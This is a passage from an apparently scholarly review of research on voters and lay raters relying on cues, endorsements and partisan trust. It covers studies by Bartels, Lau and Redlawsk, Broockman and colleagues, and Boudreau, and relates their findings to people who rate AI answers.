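Comparing informed with uninformed voters is unfair if the two groups want different things. Informed voters tend to be richer and better educated, for example, and might vote differently even if everyone knew the same facts. In *Uninformed votes*, Bartels (1996) tried to control for such differences by estimating how each voter would have voted if fully informed.

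Bartels used surveys taken after the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He compared people with similar social and demographic characteristics and measured how their votes changed with their level of political information. Suppose that among women of Ruth's age, income and religion, 60% of the badly informed vote for the incumbent president, and the share falls steadily to 45% among the best informed. The model would then give a fully informed Ruth a 45% chance of voting for the incumbent. If her actual chance, given how little she knows, is 58%, her deviation is 13 points.

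Using these estimates, Bartels found that shortcuts did not allow uninformed voters to behave as if they were informed, and that individual errors did not fully cancel out across the electorate. The average voter's probability of choosing a candidate was about 10 percentage points away from the fully informed estimate. The deviations were smaller across the whole electorate, but incumbents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats did almost 2 points better.

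The figures are probabilities, so a deviation of 10 points does not mean that one voter in ten chose the wrong candidate. In a later article, *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels reports that actual choices fell about halfway between fully informed votes and coin flips. So voters did know or infer something useful, but much less than the optimistic theory requires. They fell short even though presidential elections offer many cues. Candidates carry party labels, and voters have months to learn who supports whom.

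However, *Uninformed votes* did not record which sources each voter followed. Some voters may have relied on a cue-giver who met all four conditions and voted exactly as they would have with full knowledge, while others followed bad sources or none. The average result combines these groups. It is evidence against the idea that shortcuts generally make up for ignorance, but it could still be true that voters match their informed choices when their sources meet all four conditions.

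The estimates also rest on the doubtful assumption that people who are alike in age, income and similar respects would want the same things if they knew the same facts. Two women with Ruth's background may disagree about whether cheap insurance matters more than a wide choice of insurers, and the one who follows politics closely may do so because of her values. The model would treat the difference in their votes as an effect of information when part of it comes from their values, and would show a deviation even if both women voted as they should.

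No one in the surveys is fully informed, either. The model extrapolates from the best-informed respondents, who may know rather little. Bergan and colleagues repeat James Kuklinski and Paul Quirk's complaint, made in 2000 about research of this kind, that "even the relatively well informed fall short of being well informed". If the best-informed respondents share a mistaken belief about the economy, the estimate of the informed vote will reflect that mistake.

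### Checking votes against stated preferences

In *Voting Correctly* (1997), Richard Lau and David Redlawsk counted a vote as correct if the voter would have made the same choice with full information about the candidates, a standard that does not rely on other voters. They measured this in two ways.

A laboratory experiment measured this more directly. Participants followed an imaginary presidential campaign on a computer, where headlines about the candidates scrolled past faster than anyone could read all the stories behind them. After the participants voted, the researchers gave them much fuller information and asked whether they would still make the same choice. About 70% said they would. People dislike admitting mistakes, so this figure may be somewhat high.

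Outside the laboratory, researchers can't give voters complete information and ask them again, so Lau and Redlawsk used survey answers to work out which candidate best fitted each person's stated preferences, then compared that candidate with the person's vote. By this measure, about 75% of voters chose correctly in the presidential elections from 1972 to 1988. Coin flips between the two main candidates would have given 50%, so voters were halfway between guessing and always choosing correctly. Bartels reached roughly the same result using a different method.

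Lau and Redlawsk's 2001 paper is more damaging to the claim because it examined the shortcuts themselves. They tracked which information each participant opened during the imaginary campaign to measure reliance on five shortcuts: the candidate's party, ideology, endorsements, poll standing and appearance. Nearly everyone used some of them, especially when the choice was complicated. Using them generally made politically sophisticated participants more likely to vote correctly and the least sophisticated less likely. The paper also describes a situation in which shortcuts misled even the sophisticated.

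In the optimistic theory, shortcuts make up for a lack of knowledge, but here the people who knew the least benefited the least from them. This is probably because an endorsement is useful only to someone who knows what the endorser stands for. Lau and Redlawsk did not test people who rate AI answers, but if the same is true of those raters, showing them more endorsements would help the ones who already understand the politics of an issue and might mislead the others.

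*Informed or Influenced?* (Barbieri, 2024), a preliminary conference paper, applies a similar standard to ballot measures. Barbieri surveyed 1,157 people in California about two measures on sports betting and 1,823 in Switzerland about a corporate tax and a climate law. Respondents rated three arguments for each measure and three against it. Barbieri combined the ratings into a score from −12 to 12 and checked whether each person's vote agreed with it. People's views of the arguments predicted their votes well. Factual knowledge of the measure did not make votes more consistent with those views, much as in San Diego. Knowing where parties, interest groups or the government stood made votes more consistent when the recommendation agreed with the voter's own position, and less consistent when it did not.

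This result doesn't prove that cues lead people astray half the time. Suppose Ruth likes the arguments for a premium ceiling, then learns that the consumer group opposes this particular ceiling because it is badly drafted, and votes against it. Barbieri's measure would count her vote as inconsistent, even though an informed rater with her orientation would have voted the same way. If a test's benchmark is people's existing views of a proposal, good cues score badly when they correct a mistake, which is when they are most useful.

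Lau and Redlawsk's laboratory standard is less exposed to this problem, because they asked voters to choose again after seeing the facts. Their survey measure depends more on what people say they want, and on the researchers' judgment of which issues count and how much. If Ruth tells an interviewer that she wants low premiums but has never considered what she would give up for them, a vote that fits her answer may not serve her.

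### Giving experts and the public the same task

Another approach is to test whether people who know a subject well can do a task that has a right answer. Bergan and colleagues asked 72 state legislators and 408 members of the public, recruited through MTurk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict how members of the US House of Representatives had voted. Participants saw cues instead of names and made 30 predictions each, covering six randomly selected members and five prominent bills.

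One group saw only each member's party. Another also saw the member's gender and whether the member was in a first term. A third saw all of this plus region, religion, ethnicity and military service. Only party was really useful for predicting votes on these bills. Four of the bills had split the parties, and the fifth, a pandemic relief law called the CARES Act, had broad support from both. Someone who assumed that members voted with their party on the four divisive bills and that everyone supported the relief law would correctly predict an average of 29.5 out of 30 votes for six randomly chosen members.

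| Cues shown | State legislators | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Party only | 95% correct | 62% correct |
| Three cues | 91% correct | 59% correct |
| Seven cues | 80% correct | 60% correct |
| All participants | 86% correct | 60% correct |

The public did only slightly better than coin flips. Even the most politically attentive tenth of the public sample got just 62% right. The legislators' performance shows that the task was feasible, and that people may struggle to use a cue even when anyone can read it.

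Bergan and colleagues suggest that legislators did better because they put less weight on irrelevant cues. On a five-point scale of usefulness, both groups rated party highly, but the public rated every other cue slightly above the midpoint, while legislators rated them near the bottom. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the public did almost as badly when party was the only cue. To use a member's party, participants also had to know which party supported the bill, and many people probably did not. Ruth would face the same difficulty if she knew that a politician had endorsed an AI answer but not what that politician thought about insurance.

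Effort may also account for some of the difference. The public participants earned 50 cents for the whole survey, less than two cents per prediction, and had little reason to think hard. The legislators were volunteers, about 1% of the 7,114 invited, and may have been unusually interested. So the figures don't measure how much better the average legislator is at predicting than the average citizen.

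The task also does not test orientation. Participants were predicting what somebody else had done, so they did not need to know what they themselves wanted or whether they shared a source's values. This gives the task a clear right answer, but the study tests only whether people can draw the correct conclusion from a cue. A person could do that perfectly and still follow a group whose interests differ from their own. Other experiments with objectively correct answers have added a source who may lie.

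Even the legislators made mistakes, and they made more as irrelevant facts were added. Lupia notes that legislators themselves rely on shortcuts for most bills, so expert verdicts are not free of the problem they are supposed to help measure. Mistakes by experts can distort comparisons between raters. For example, if an informed rater is right 86% of the time when choosing between two answers, and Ruth copies every choice, Ruth will match the informed rater 100% of the time but be right only 86% of the time. A rater who was always right would match the informed rater only 86% of the time, and would therefore score lower than Ruth on agreement.

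### Individual match and pooled match

The studies also differ in whether they examine individual voters or groups. An individual match means a lay rater gives the same verdict as an informed rater with the same orientation. A pooled match means only that the average or majority verdict of lay raters is the same as that of informed raters.

Lupia compared vote shares, which are evidence of a pooled match. Suppose 60 out of 100 badly informed voters supported a measure, and so did 60 out of 100 well-informed voters with the same mix of orientations. These totals would match even if, with more information, 20 of the badly informed supporters would have opposed the measure and 20 of the badly informed opponents would have supported it. In that case, 40 people would have voted against their own interests.

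Whether this matters depends on what the verdicts are for. If Ruth is deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's answer, somebody else's opposite mistake does not help her. A developer who averages many ratings, or trains a reward model on them, may care mainly about the pooled verdict. Lay ratings could then be useful even when most raters know little, provided their mistakes cancel out.

Mistakes cancel well when raters make them independently. Take 101 raters who share an orientation, so that one of two answers is better for all of them. Each rater has a 60% chance of picking it, and no rater's mistake makes another's more likely. The chance that at least 51 of them pick the better answer is

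∑ₖ₌₅₁¹⁰¹ C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98.

Here *k* is the number of raters who pick the better answer, and C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters out of 101. A single rater is wrong 40% of the time, but the majority is wrong only about 2% of the time.

A cue can improve every rater's judgment and still make the majority verdict less accurate. Suppose all 101 raters follow a source that is right 80% of the time. Each rater's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 80%, because all the raters are now wrong whenever the source is wrong.

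This can happen even when only some raters follow the source. If 20 of the 101 raters follow it and the other 81 judge independently, the majority is right about 87% of the time. The majority is almost certain to be right when the source is right, but when the source is wrong, at least 51 of the 81 independent raters must be right, which happens only about a third of the time. If 40 raters follow the source, the independent raters can almost never make up for its mistakes, and the majority is right about 80% of the time, the same as if everyone followed.

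These figures assume a source that is right 80% of the time. Following one that is right 99% of the time would make both the individuals and the majority more accurate. The majority also does better if the raters divide almost equally among nine sources that are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. Each rater is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right 98% of the time, as it was when everyone judged alone. This gain is lost if the sources all make the same mistakes, as nine consumer groups would if they relied on one faulty estimate of what a ceiling would do to premiums.

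In the presidential elections that Bartels studied, voters' errors were partly independent and partly shared. Independent deviations of 10 points would have canceled out almost completely across tens of millions of voters. Incumbents still gained almost 5 points, so a good part of the error must have been common to many voters. Shared errors are a problem for anyone who pools ratings, because adding more raters of the same kind does not remove them.

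The public's 60% accuracy in the experiment by Bergan and colleagues is not enough to predict how well a majority of the same people would have done. If each person guessed wrong about different members of Congress, pooling would have helped a great deal. But people who assumed that the parties had split over the relief law would all have made the same mistakes about it, so a majority of them would have been wrong too. To predict how good a pooled AI rating will be, a developer would likewise need to know both how often raters are wrong and how often they are wrong about the same answers.

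## Whether the source shares the rater's orientation, and whether the rater can tell

A source meets the orientation condition if it shares Ruth's aims or if she knows that its aims differ from hers. If she follows a group without realizing that it shares her aims, she still gets the right answer, by luck. If the group opposes her aims, she has to know that, because its endorsement is then a reason to vote the other way.

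Suppose that on a ballot measure, whatever helps insurers hurts drivers, and every group backs the choice that serves its own side 90% of the time. A rater who knows which side each group is on can follow the friendly groups and do the opposite of what the hostile ones recommend, and she will match the informed verdict 90% of the time. If she instead assumes every unfamiliar group is friendly and half of them are hostile, she will match it 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 50%, of the time, which is no better than chance. If seven in ten groups are friendly, she will match it 66% of the time. How much she loses by assuming agreement therefore depends on how many of the endorsements she sees come from friendly groups.

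### An opponent's endorsement as a clue

Real disputes are rarely this simple. In the earlier example with positions on a line, Ruth gained little by reversing a distant group's advice. A legislator's vote on a bill is closer to the simple case, because it can only be yes or no and a lobbying group usually wants one of the two. A supporter of gun control who hears that the National Rifle Association (NRA) rates her representative at 100 out of 100 can conclude that he votes against gun control, and support him less. To do this, she must know the NRA's position, just as voters in McKelvey and Ordeshook's model of endorsements know the endorsing group's position. Someone who doesn't know it ought to ignore the rating, and if everyone in that situation did, endorsements would be harmless at worst.

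Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023) argued in *Heuristic Projection* that voters who don't know what a lobbying group stands for assume it shares their views, rather than ignoring its endorsements. They called this heuristic projection. It resembles the false consensus effect, which psychologists found in the 1970s, in which people with no good information about what others think tend to assume that others agree with them. One of the paper's examples is Americans for Prosperity, which opposes taxes. A voter who wants higher taxes on the rich, and does not know what the group stands for, would take its praise of her representative as good news.

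They first surveyed 3,178 Americans in October 2017 to find out what people know about such groups. Each person placed two interest groups on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, or answered "don't know". The two were chosen at random from the 45 groups with the largest campaign receipts in 2016. The researchers checked the placements against scores that estimate a group's ideology from campaign finance records.

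About 40% of the answers were "don't know", and another 15% were the midpoint of the scale, which can also mean no opinion. People were only about 10 percentage points more likely to call a liberal group liberal than to call a conservative group liberal. Their placements also followed their own politics. Although everyone was given groups from the same list, liberals most often placed a group as liberal, moderates as moderate and conservatives as conservative. Liberals judging a conservative group were more likely to call it liberal or moderate than conservative, and conservatives made the reverse mistake. Of the people who placed both of their groups, 36% put the more liberal one farther to the left, compared with the 43% expected from random answers.

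People were better at telling which side a group was on when its name made that clear. In another survey, the same researchers asked which of two opposed groups was more likely to favor a given policy. When the choice was between the NRA and the Brady Campaign to Prevent Gun Violence, 76% correctly said that the Brady Campaign would favor background checks for gun buyers. But only 24% correctly said that Prosperity PAC, rather than the Jobs, Opportunities, and Education PAC, would favor expanding charter schools, probably because many went by the word "education". Names can also mislead people who follow politics closely. The Campaign for Working Families is a conservative group, but among the most politically knowledgeable fifth of respondents, only 44% of those who tried to place it did so correctly.

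But admitting ignorance is different from projecting. The people who answered "don't know" might well have ignored an endorsement from the same group, and a survey that asked only about the groups could not show whether they would have.

### What people did with real ratings

The other two studies by Broockman and colleagues therefore showed people actual ratings of their own representatives in Congress. Both used the same two surveys, one of 3,958 people in 2018 and a repeat with 3,892 people in 2020, with predictions registered in advance. The researchers chose 17 groups and paired each with a bill close to its main concern. The League of Conservation Voters, for example, was paired with a bill that would let people spray pesticides near water without a permit.

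Participants first said how they would vote on eight or nine of the bills. They then saw their representative's name and party, along with a randomly chosen group's rating of the representative out of 100. In 2018, only a quarter of the sample saw a rating, and the rest served as a comparison. Finally, everyone guessed how the representative had voted on the bills.

People who saw no rating guessed 68% of the votes correctly, presumably with help from the party label. Seeing a relevant group's rating changed accuracy on the matching bill by −0.3 percentage points in 2018 and +1.7 points in 2020. The 2018 change is indistinguishable from zero. The 2020 change is statistically significant but small, and nearly all of it came from one group, the Human Rights Campaign, which works for gay and transgender rights. Participants who had answered all four questions on a political knowledge test gained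 2.6 and 3.6 points, but neither gain was clearly different from zero. For most groups, the ratings predicted the votes well even after allowing for party. Participants also understood that a high rating meant the group usually agreed with the representative, but they seem not to have known what the group wanted.

The ratings did affect their judgments, however. In 2018, people who saw a positive rating thought their representative agreed with them on an average of 0.36 more bills, out of eight or nine, than people who saw a negative one did. The 2020 survey found nearly the same result.

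The final study measured support for the representative with questions about approval, favorability and voting intention. In the 2020 survey, a positive rating raised support by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a negative one, a modest effect given that Democrats and Republicans differ by about one standard deviation when they evaluate a representative of a given party. But support rose even when the positive rating came from a group on the opposite side of the issue from the participant. Support did not detectably depend on whether the rating implied that the representative had voted as the participant wanted.

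People cared how their representatives voted but could not work out the votes from the ratings. For another project, the researchers told the comparison group how their representatives had really voted, and this had very large effects on support.

Broockman and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, that a person who sees "100 out of 100" may simply react to a good score without forming any view of the group. This would explain the rise in support, and perhaps the perceived agreement too, if people assume that a representative who sounds good must agree with them. It would not explain the earlier survey, in which people placed groups near themselves without seeing any score. If Ruth is projecting, she needs to know what the group stands for, but if she is reacting to the score, that information may not help unless it makes her stop and think. Broockman and colleagues cite experiments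 in which people drew the right conclusion once they had extra information about a group, so a lack of knowledge is probably a large part of the problem.

These findings are hard to square with Lupia's account of the 1988 insurance vote, in which badly informed voters used the industry's position as a reason to vote the other way. The results differ partly because voters can easily guess that the insurance industry wants higher profits, but have little basis for guessing what Prosperity PAC wants. The study designs also differ. Lupia compared voters who already knew the industry's position with voters who did not, and those who knew it may also have been the ones who understood what it implied. Broockman and colleagues gave ratings to people at random, so many recipients had never thought about the group before. A developer who printed endorsements next to AI answers would also be giving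 cues to people who may never have thought about the source, and would have more reason to expect Broockman and colleagues' result than Lupia's. This is an inference, since neither study involved AI.

Broockman and colleagues caution that their evidence comes entirely from surveys. In real campaigns, the effects may fade quickly or disappear when rival candidates explain who is behind an endorsement. Voters may also look mainly for endorsements from groups they already know. The researchers leave open whether projection noticeably affects elections. Their main conclusion is that scholars should stop assuming that such cues help.

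If raters do project, pooling their verdicts will not remove the effect, because both the endorsing group's allies and its opponents move toward the endorsed option. When people interpret an endorsement correctly, the opponents move away, so the average of a mixed crowd may barely change. With projection, an AI answer endorsed by an unfamiliar group might gain approval from both sides of an issue without being any more acceptable to either. This too is an inference, since nobody in these studies rated an AI answer.

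### Likeness that bears on the question and likeness that does not

When Ruth judges a source's orientation, the easiest thing for her to notice is whether the source resembles her. In *On Hearing and Interpreting Political Messages*, James Kuklinski and Norman Hurley (1994) tested whether sharing a politician's race affects listeners' agreement. They gave people a statement that black Americans should rely more on themselves to get ahead, and attributed it to different politicians. Black listeners were more likely to agree when they believed the speaker was Jesse Jackson or Clarence Thomas, both black, than George Bush or Edward Kennedy, both white.

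Each of these pairs combines a liberal Democrat (Jackson or Kennedy) with a conservative (Thomas or Bush), so a listener looking for a political ally should have trusted one member of each pair and doubted the other. Still, the listeners' response was not unreasonable, because a call for self-reliance may sound like encouragement from someone who has faced the same obstacles and like an excuse for doing nothing from someone who hasn't. The speaker's race was therefore some evidence of what he meant, but it was poor evidence of which policies he would support, since Thomas opposed affirmative action and Jackson defended it.

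A source's politics can mislead raters in the same way even when the question isn't political. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) had people decide whether colored shapes were "blaps", a made-up category. In a learning stage, participants answered questions about shapes and politics, and after each answer they saw how one of four sources had replied. They believed the sources were earlier participants, but a computer program generated the replies. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions and two on 20%. Within each pair, one source classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

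Participants then classified 120 new shapes, knowing they could earn a bonus for doing well. For each shape, they chose which of two sources to consult before settling on an answer. If they had no preference, they would have consulted each source 25% of the time. The table shows how often they consulted each source and how they had rated its competence at shapes, from 0 to 100, in the original experiment and a repeat.

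| Source | Consulted, original | Consulted, repeat | Rated competence, original | Rated competence, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, 80% right | 33% | 33% | 75 | 72 |
| Like-minded, 50% right | 30% | 27% | 69 | 67 |
| Not like-minded, 80% right | 24% | 23% | 63 | 62 |
| Not like-minded, 50% right | 13% | 18% | 56 | 58 |

In both experiments, people thought a politically like-minded source who was guessing was better at the shape task than an accurate source with different politics. They also consulted the guesser more often in both, but in the repeat the difference was too small to rule out chance.

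The table implies that someone in the original experiment who picked sources at random would have consulted ones that were right 65% of the time on average. Someone who picked an accurate source whenever the pair included one would have reached 75%. The participants reached about 67%, only a fifth of the possible improvement. Not all of the shortfall is due to politics, because they had seen only 20 shape answers from each source and some probably hadn't noticed which sources were accurate.

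Marks and colleagues let people continue to the second stage only if they could correctly identify which sources were politically similar to them. This excluded 57 of the 154 people who finished the learning stage of the original experiment, so the results describe people who had noticed the sources' politics. No rule determined which shapes were blaps, so participants could not learn to check the advice themselves. A rater who knows nothing about insurance is in much the same position when a chatbot makes a claim about insurers.

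A resemblance between the source and the rater counts as shared orientation only if it affects which answer is better for the rater. The consumer group's concern for drivers' bills counts for Ruth. Its views on abortion do not, and neither does its party if, as in 1988, the parties are not divided over insurance.

Rating a single AI answer can require judgments about both values and facts. A like-minded adviser can help Ruth decide whether lower premiums are worth having fewer insurers, but the adviser's political views are irrelevant to how many insurers would leave, just as political views were irrelevant to the shapes in the experiments by Marks and colleagues. Those experiments suggest that raters may not separate these judgments, and may judge an answer more accurate because they like its politics.

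### Whether to trust one's own side more

Some philosophers, including Rini (2017) in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, defend giving fellow partisans more credence. Rini argues that some forms of partisanship are consistent with being a virtuous thinker. On this view, a person's party broadly reflects their values. Someone who learns that a speaker belongs to her party therefore learns that the speaker tends to get questions of value right, as she sees them. This gives her a reason to rely on the speaker's judgment about such questions more than on a stranger's, and much more than on an opponent's. Rini calls party "a reasonable proxy for epistemic peerhood", meaning that it is a fair sign that someone's judgment deserves as much weight as one's own.

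Rini extends the argument to some questions of fact. Anyone who passes on political news has decided that it matters, and that decision draws on values, so a fellow partisan is a better guide to which news is important. Rini limits the claim to particular subjects and accepts that partisanship becomes a vice when people carry the extra trust into matters unrelated to politics, as participants did with the shapes.

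The philosopher Alex Worsnip replied that being a good judge of which claims would be important if true does not make someone a good judge of which claims are true. Ruth's fellow partisan may be right that she should care whether insurers leave the state, but have no idea whether they will. According to Millar (2023), in *Partisan Epistemology and Misplaced Trust*, the philosopher Neil Levy defended Rini by arguing that many questions that look purely factual are partly about values. The claim that "few insurers would leave" is an example, since an adviser who cares about drivers in remote towns might count the loss of two small companies as serious, while one who cares about the state as a whole might not. But once Ruth and her adviser have agreed on what to count, values don't help them predict the number.

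Party may also be a worse sign of values than the argument requires. In *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, Woodard points out that a party's positions on abortion and gun control have little to do with each other, so someone who takes the party's line on everything is unlikely to be following one set of values. Woodard also cites experiments by Howard Lavine and colleagues, who asked partisans to choose between policies. With no party labels, people chose the policy closer to their own stated values. When they learned that their party endorsed the other policy, their chance of choosing in line with those values fell by more than 30 percentage points. This did not happen to people with mixed feelings about their party.

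Woodard accepts that deferring to fellow partisans could often be reasonable if people formed their values independently and then chose a party that shared them, but objects that people mostly join a party early in life and take their values from it. If Ruth got her values from her party, her agreement with it is weak evidence that the party will serve her.

C. Thi Nguyen (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, describes how extra trust in one's own side can close a community off. In what Nguyen calls an epistemic bubble, people don't hear outside voices, and the cure is exposure to them. In an echo chamber, members hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. Members must share certain core beliefs, and they regard others who hold those beliefs as unusually reliable. They also expect outsiders to attack the group, so an outsider's criticism seems to prove them right, and more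 exposure to outsiders can strengthen the distrust. Someone who grew up in an echo chamber may check every claim carefully against the sources she trusts and still be misled because she trusts the wrong ones, so Nguyen does not think that members must be lazy or stupid.

A person could end up in an echo chamber by applying Rini's rule too widely. Rini thinks Ruth should treat shared values as one reason among others to trust a source on certain subjects. In an echo chamber, people also use agreement to judge whether a source is knowledgeable and honest, so agreement decides three of the four conditions for following a source.

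### A like-minded source that is mistaken

The dispute matters most when a source wants what the rater wants but is wrong about how to get it. Suppose the consumer group, like Ruth, wants low bills and enough insurers to choose from, and sincerely believes that a strict ceiling would deliver both. But many insurers would leave, and the rest would stop accepting drivers with old cars, including Ruth. An informed rater with her orientation would mark down the chatbot's answer that few insurers would leave. The insurers' association employs an economist who has studied other states' ceilings and correctly predicts the exits. Ruth shares the consumer group's goals and knows that the economist works for the other side.

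Woodard distinguishes two ways of deferring. A person can believe that the minimum wage should be $15 because Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, says so. Or she can believe Sanders when he says that a $15 wage would reduce poverty without affecting unemployment, and conclude for herself that it is a good idea. Philosophers have mostly worried about the first, because it can mean letting someone else decide what one values. The second is the danger for Ruth, because the consumer group shares her values but she would go wrong by accepting its forecast.

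Rini's argument gives Ruth good reason to listen to the group about whether a wide choice of insurers is worth paying for. It gives her much less reason to accept the group's estimate of how many will leave, or none if Worsnip is right. Millar reaches a similar position by separating competence from benevolence, meaning how likely a source is to be guided by the listener's interests. Millar thinks it reasonable to prefer the source on one's own side when both are equally qualified, but not when the other is far more competent. Millar's main example is a conservative deciding whether to believe Anthony Fauci, an infectious disease expert, or Tucker Carlson, a television host, about the safety of COVID-19 vaccines. Even a conservative who considers Fauci biased knows that he has the relevant training and that Carlson does not.

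Levy would give more weight to benevolence, since an expert who is hostile may use his knowledge against the listener. The disagreement can be put in numbers. Say the consumer group is right about what insurers will do 55% of the time, and the economist would privately get it right 90% of the time. If he reports his finding honestly with probability *h* and otherwise reports the opposite, his public forecast is right with probability

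0.90*h* + 0.10(1 − *h*).

This exceeds 55% when *h* is above about 56%. Ruth should therefore believe the economist over her own side even if she thinks there is a 40% chance that he is lying, but she should believe her own side if she thinks the chance is 50%. Neither competence nor benevolence always matters more, and Ruth needs to know more than whose side each source is on.

Millar gives a reason to think that *h* is often high. A scientist who makes a false statement in public misleads allies as well as opponents, so a conservative who believes that Fauci favors Democrats should not expect him to deceive Democrats about a disease. This argument is weaker for the economist, because the association can privately tell its members what it really expects, and the members would gain if the public overestimated how many insurers would leave.

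Ruth is worse off if the consumer group has become an echo chamber. As in Calvert's model, advice that goes against the adviser's bias is strong evidence. If a driver who had backed the ceiling for years told Ruth that insurers were already closing their local offices, she should take it more seriously than the same report from the economist. But if members must support the ceiling to stay in good standing, a driver who notices the closures has a reason to keep quiet, and the others have a reason to treat him as a traitor if he speaks up. Ruth would then hear about the closures only from the economist, whom she has learned to ignore.

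## Whether the source knows the answer and has reason to tell the truth

If the insurers' economist would lose his career by publishing a false forecast, Ruth could believe him even though he works for the other side. In Lupia and McCubbins's model of persuasion, a large enough penalty for lying, or a high enough chance of being checked, can take the place of common interests. Boudreau tested this in the laboratory and published the main experiment in 2009 as *Closing the Gap*. Subjects solved math problems, which have right answers, and Boudreau controlled what the source knew and what it could gain by lying.

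### An endorser who knows the answer and may lie

The 369 subjects were students at a large public university. Those in the control group worked alone on 24 two-choice problems from the SAT, an American college entrance test, with 60 seconds for each. A right answer earned 50 cents, a wrong one cost 50 cents, and a blank cost nothing.

The other subjects had help from an endorser, a student whom Boudreau picked at random and showed the correct answers. For each problem, the endorser ticked one of the two answers and Boudreau read it aloud. Everyone knew that the endorser had seen the correct answer and was free to tick the wrong one. Subjects could not judge the endorser, who sat behind a partition, by looks or tone of voice.

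Boudreau then varied the endorser's pay. With common interests, the endorser gained 50 cents for every subject who got the problem right. With conflicting interests, the endorser gained 50 cents for every subject who got it wrong and lost 50 cents for every subject who got it right. In the sessions with conflicting interests, Boudreau added either a penalty for lying or a chance that the endorser's statement would be checked. If a check caught a lie, the endorser lost $2 and Boudreau read out the correct answer instead. Subjects knew the size of the penalty or the chance of a check, but not whether a check had taken place.

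A session usually had 11 subjects besides the endorser. An endorser with conflicting interests gained $5.50 if all 11 believed a lie and lost $5.50 if all 11 believed the truth, so a successful lie left the endorser $11 better off than telling the truth and being believed. A $15 penalty for lying therefore made honesty the better choice whatever the subjects did, while a penalty of $5 or $1 did not.

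The table shows average earnings per problem, in cents, out of a possible 50. Low scorers had SAT math scores between 450 and 620, and high scorers had between 740 and 800.

| Condition | All subjects | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No endorser | 13 | 7 | 25 |
| Common interests | 42 | 36 | 42 |
| $15 penalty | 39 | 36 | 43 |
| Certain check | 39 | 43 | 42 |
| $5 penalty | 10 | 6 | 19 |
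| $1 penalty | 17 | 13 | 23 |
| 90% chance of a check | 25 | 25 | 27 |
| 70% chance of a check | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| 50% chance of a check | 23 | 26 | 25 |
| 30% chance of a check | 8 | 2 | 15 |

Subjects earned at least three times as much as those who worked alone when the endorser shared their interests, faced a $15 penalty for lying, or was certain to be checked. Low scorers gained the most. Without an endorser, they earned 18 cents less per problem than high scorers, but under these three conditions the gap was too small to distinguish from zero, as the theory of cue-taking predicts.

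Weaker incentives produced small gains or none, and the gains did not rise steadily with the strength of the incentive. Subjects did better with a $1 penalty than with a $5 one, and better with a 50% chance of a check than with a 70% chance. Only the $1 penalty and the 90% and 50% checks raised overall earnings by more than chance would explain. The small number of endorsers may partly explain this inconsistency. Each session had one endorser, so the 33 subjects in the 90% condition probably heard only about three in total, and one unusually honest or dishonest endorser could have shifted the average.

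High scorers did not gain from any of the weaker incentives. The gap between the two groups also disappeared with a 70% chance of a check, but partly because high scorers earned 10 cents less than those who worked alone. A narrower gap therefore does not always mean that the source helped.

Subjects could have earned more by trusting the endorser more. With a 90% chance of a check, the answer that Boudreau read aloud would be right at least nine times in ten on average, even if the endorser always lied. Someone who always followed it could expect to earn at least

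0.90 × 50 − 0.10 × 50 = 40 cents

per problem, but subjects averaged 25. Even with a certain check, when following could not go wrong, they earned only 39 cents out of 50. Broockman and colleagues found people making the opposite mistake, treating unfamiliar groups as allies. Boudreau's subjects knew that the endorser would profit from their errors, and many seem to have given this more weight than the check that protected them.

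The experiment shows that people can match an informed judgment when they can see why the source would be honest. It does not test the other conditions. Boudreau made sure that the endorser knew the answer, and subjects knew what they wanted because of the payments. There could be no difference in values, because the right answer to a math problem is the same for everyone.

Boudreau's payments also suggest that a penalty that keeps a source honest with a small audience might not do so with a large one. An endorser with conflicting interests gained $1 for each subject who believed a lie instead of the truth. A $15 penalty was enough to deter lying with 11 subjects, but with 100 subjects a successful lie would have been worth $100. If a developer showed one source's endorsements to thousands of raters, the source would have even more to gain by lying. This is an inference, as Boudreau did not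 vary the size of the audience.

### Two safeguards and two experts

Real sources often face more than one pressure to be honest. A politician who lies may lose their reputation and also be questioned by journalists. Boudreau therefore ran further sessions that combined a penalty for lying with a chance that the source's statement would be checked.

| Combination | Penalty alone | Check alone | Both |
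|---|---|---|---|
| $1 penalty, 30% check | 17 | 8 | 26 |
| $1 penalty, 70% check | 17 | 16 | 29 |
| $1 penalty, 90% check | 17 | 25 | 28 |
| $1 penalty, certain check | 17 | 43 | 47 |
| $15 penalty, 30% check | 39 | 8 | 38 |

Two weak safeguards together clearly improved on either one alone, but adding a weak safeguard to a strong one made no detectable difference. Boudreau attributes this to people saving mental effort by using only as many cues as they need. A simpler explanation for the $15 penalty is that it already made honesty the endorser's best choice, so a second safeguard could change little. The earnings do not show whether the weak combinations worked by making endorsers more honest or by making subjects more willing to believe them.

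In another experiment, Boudreau and McCubbins had 78 students listen to two competing experts, while another 66 worked alone. Both experts had seen the correct answer. One gained when subjects answered correctly, and the other gained when subjects answered incorrectly. The subjects knew that the experts had opposing interests, but not which expert wanted them to be right. In the accompanying model, a listener in this position can learn nothing from the experts, because she cannot tell which to believe if they disagree, and both may be lying if they agree. She does best to ignore them and rely on what she already thought.

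The results were close to this prediction. The friendly expert told the truth in 10 of 12 trials and the hostile expert in 3 of 12. Subjects earned 19 cents per problem, compared with 13 cents for those who worked alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They did not know which expert was friendly. If they had known and had always followed that expert, they would have earned about 33 cents per problem, given how often the friendly expert told the truth.

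When each expert faced a $15 penalty for lying, 23 of 24 statements were true and subjects earned 43 cents. When statements were certain to be checked, all 24 were true and subjects earned the full 50 cents.

Boudreau and McCubbins treat this as a warning to people who hope that citizens will learn by listening to rival experts. The warning applies best when listeners know nothing about the speakers. Ruth is in a better position than Boudreau's subjects because she knows that the economist works for insurers. Also, the experts in the laboratory could only name an answer, whereas real experts give reasons and criticize each other's, and a listener may learn from that.

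### When a reliable cue meets an exception

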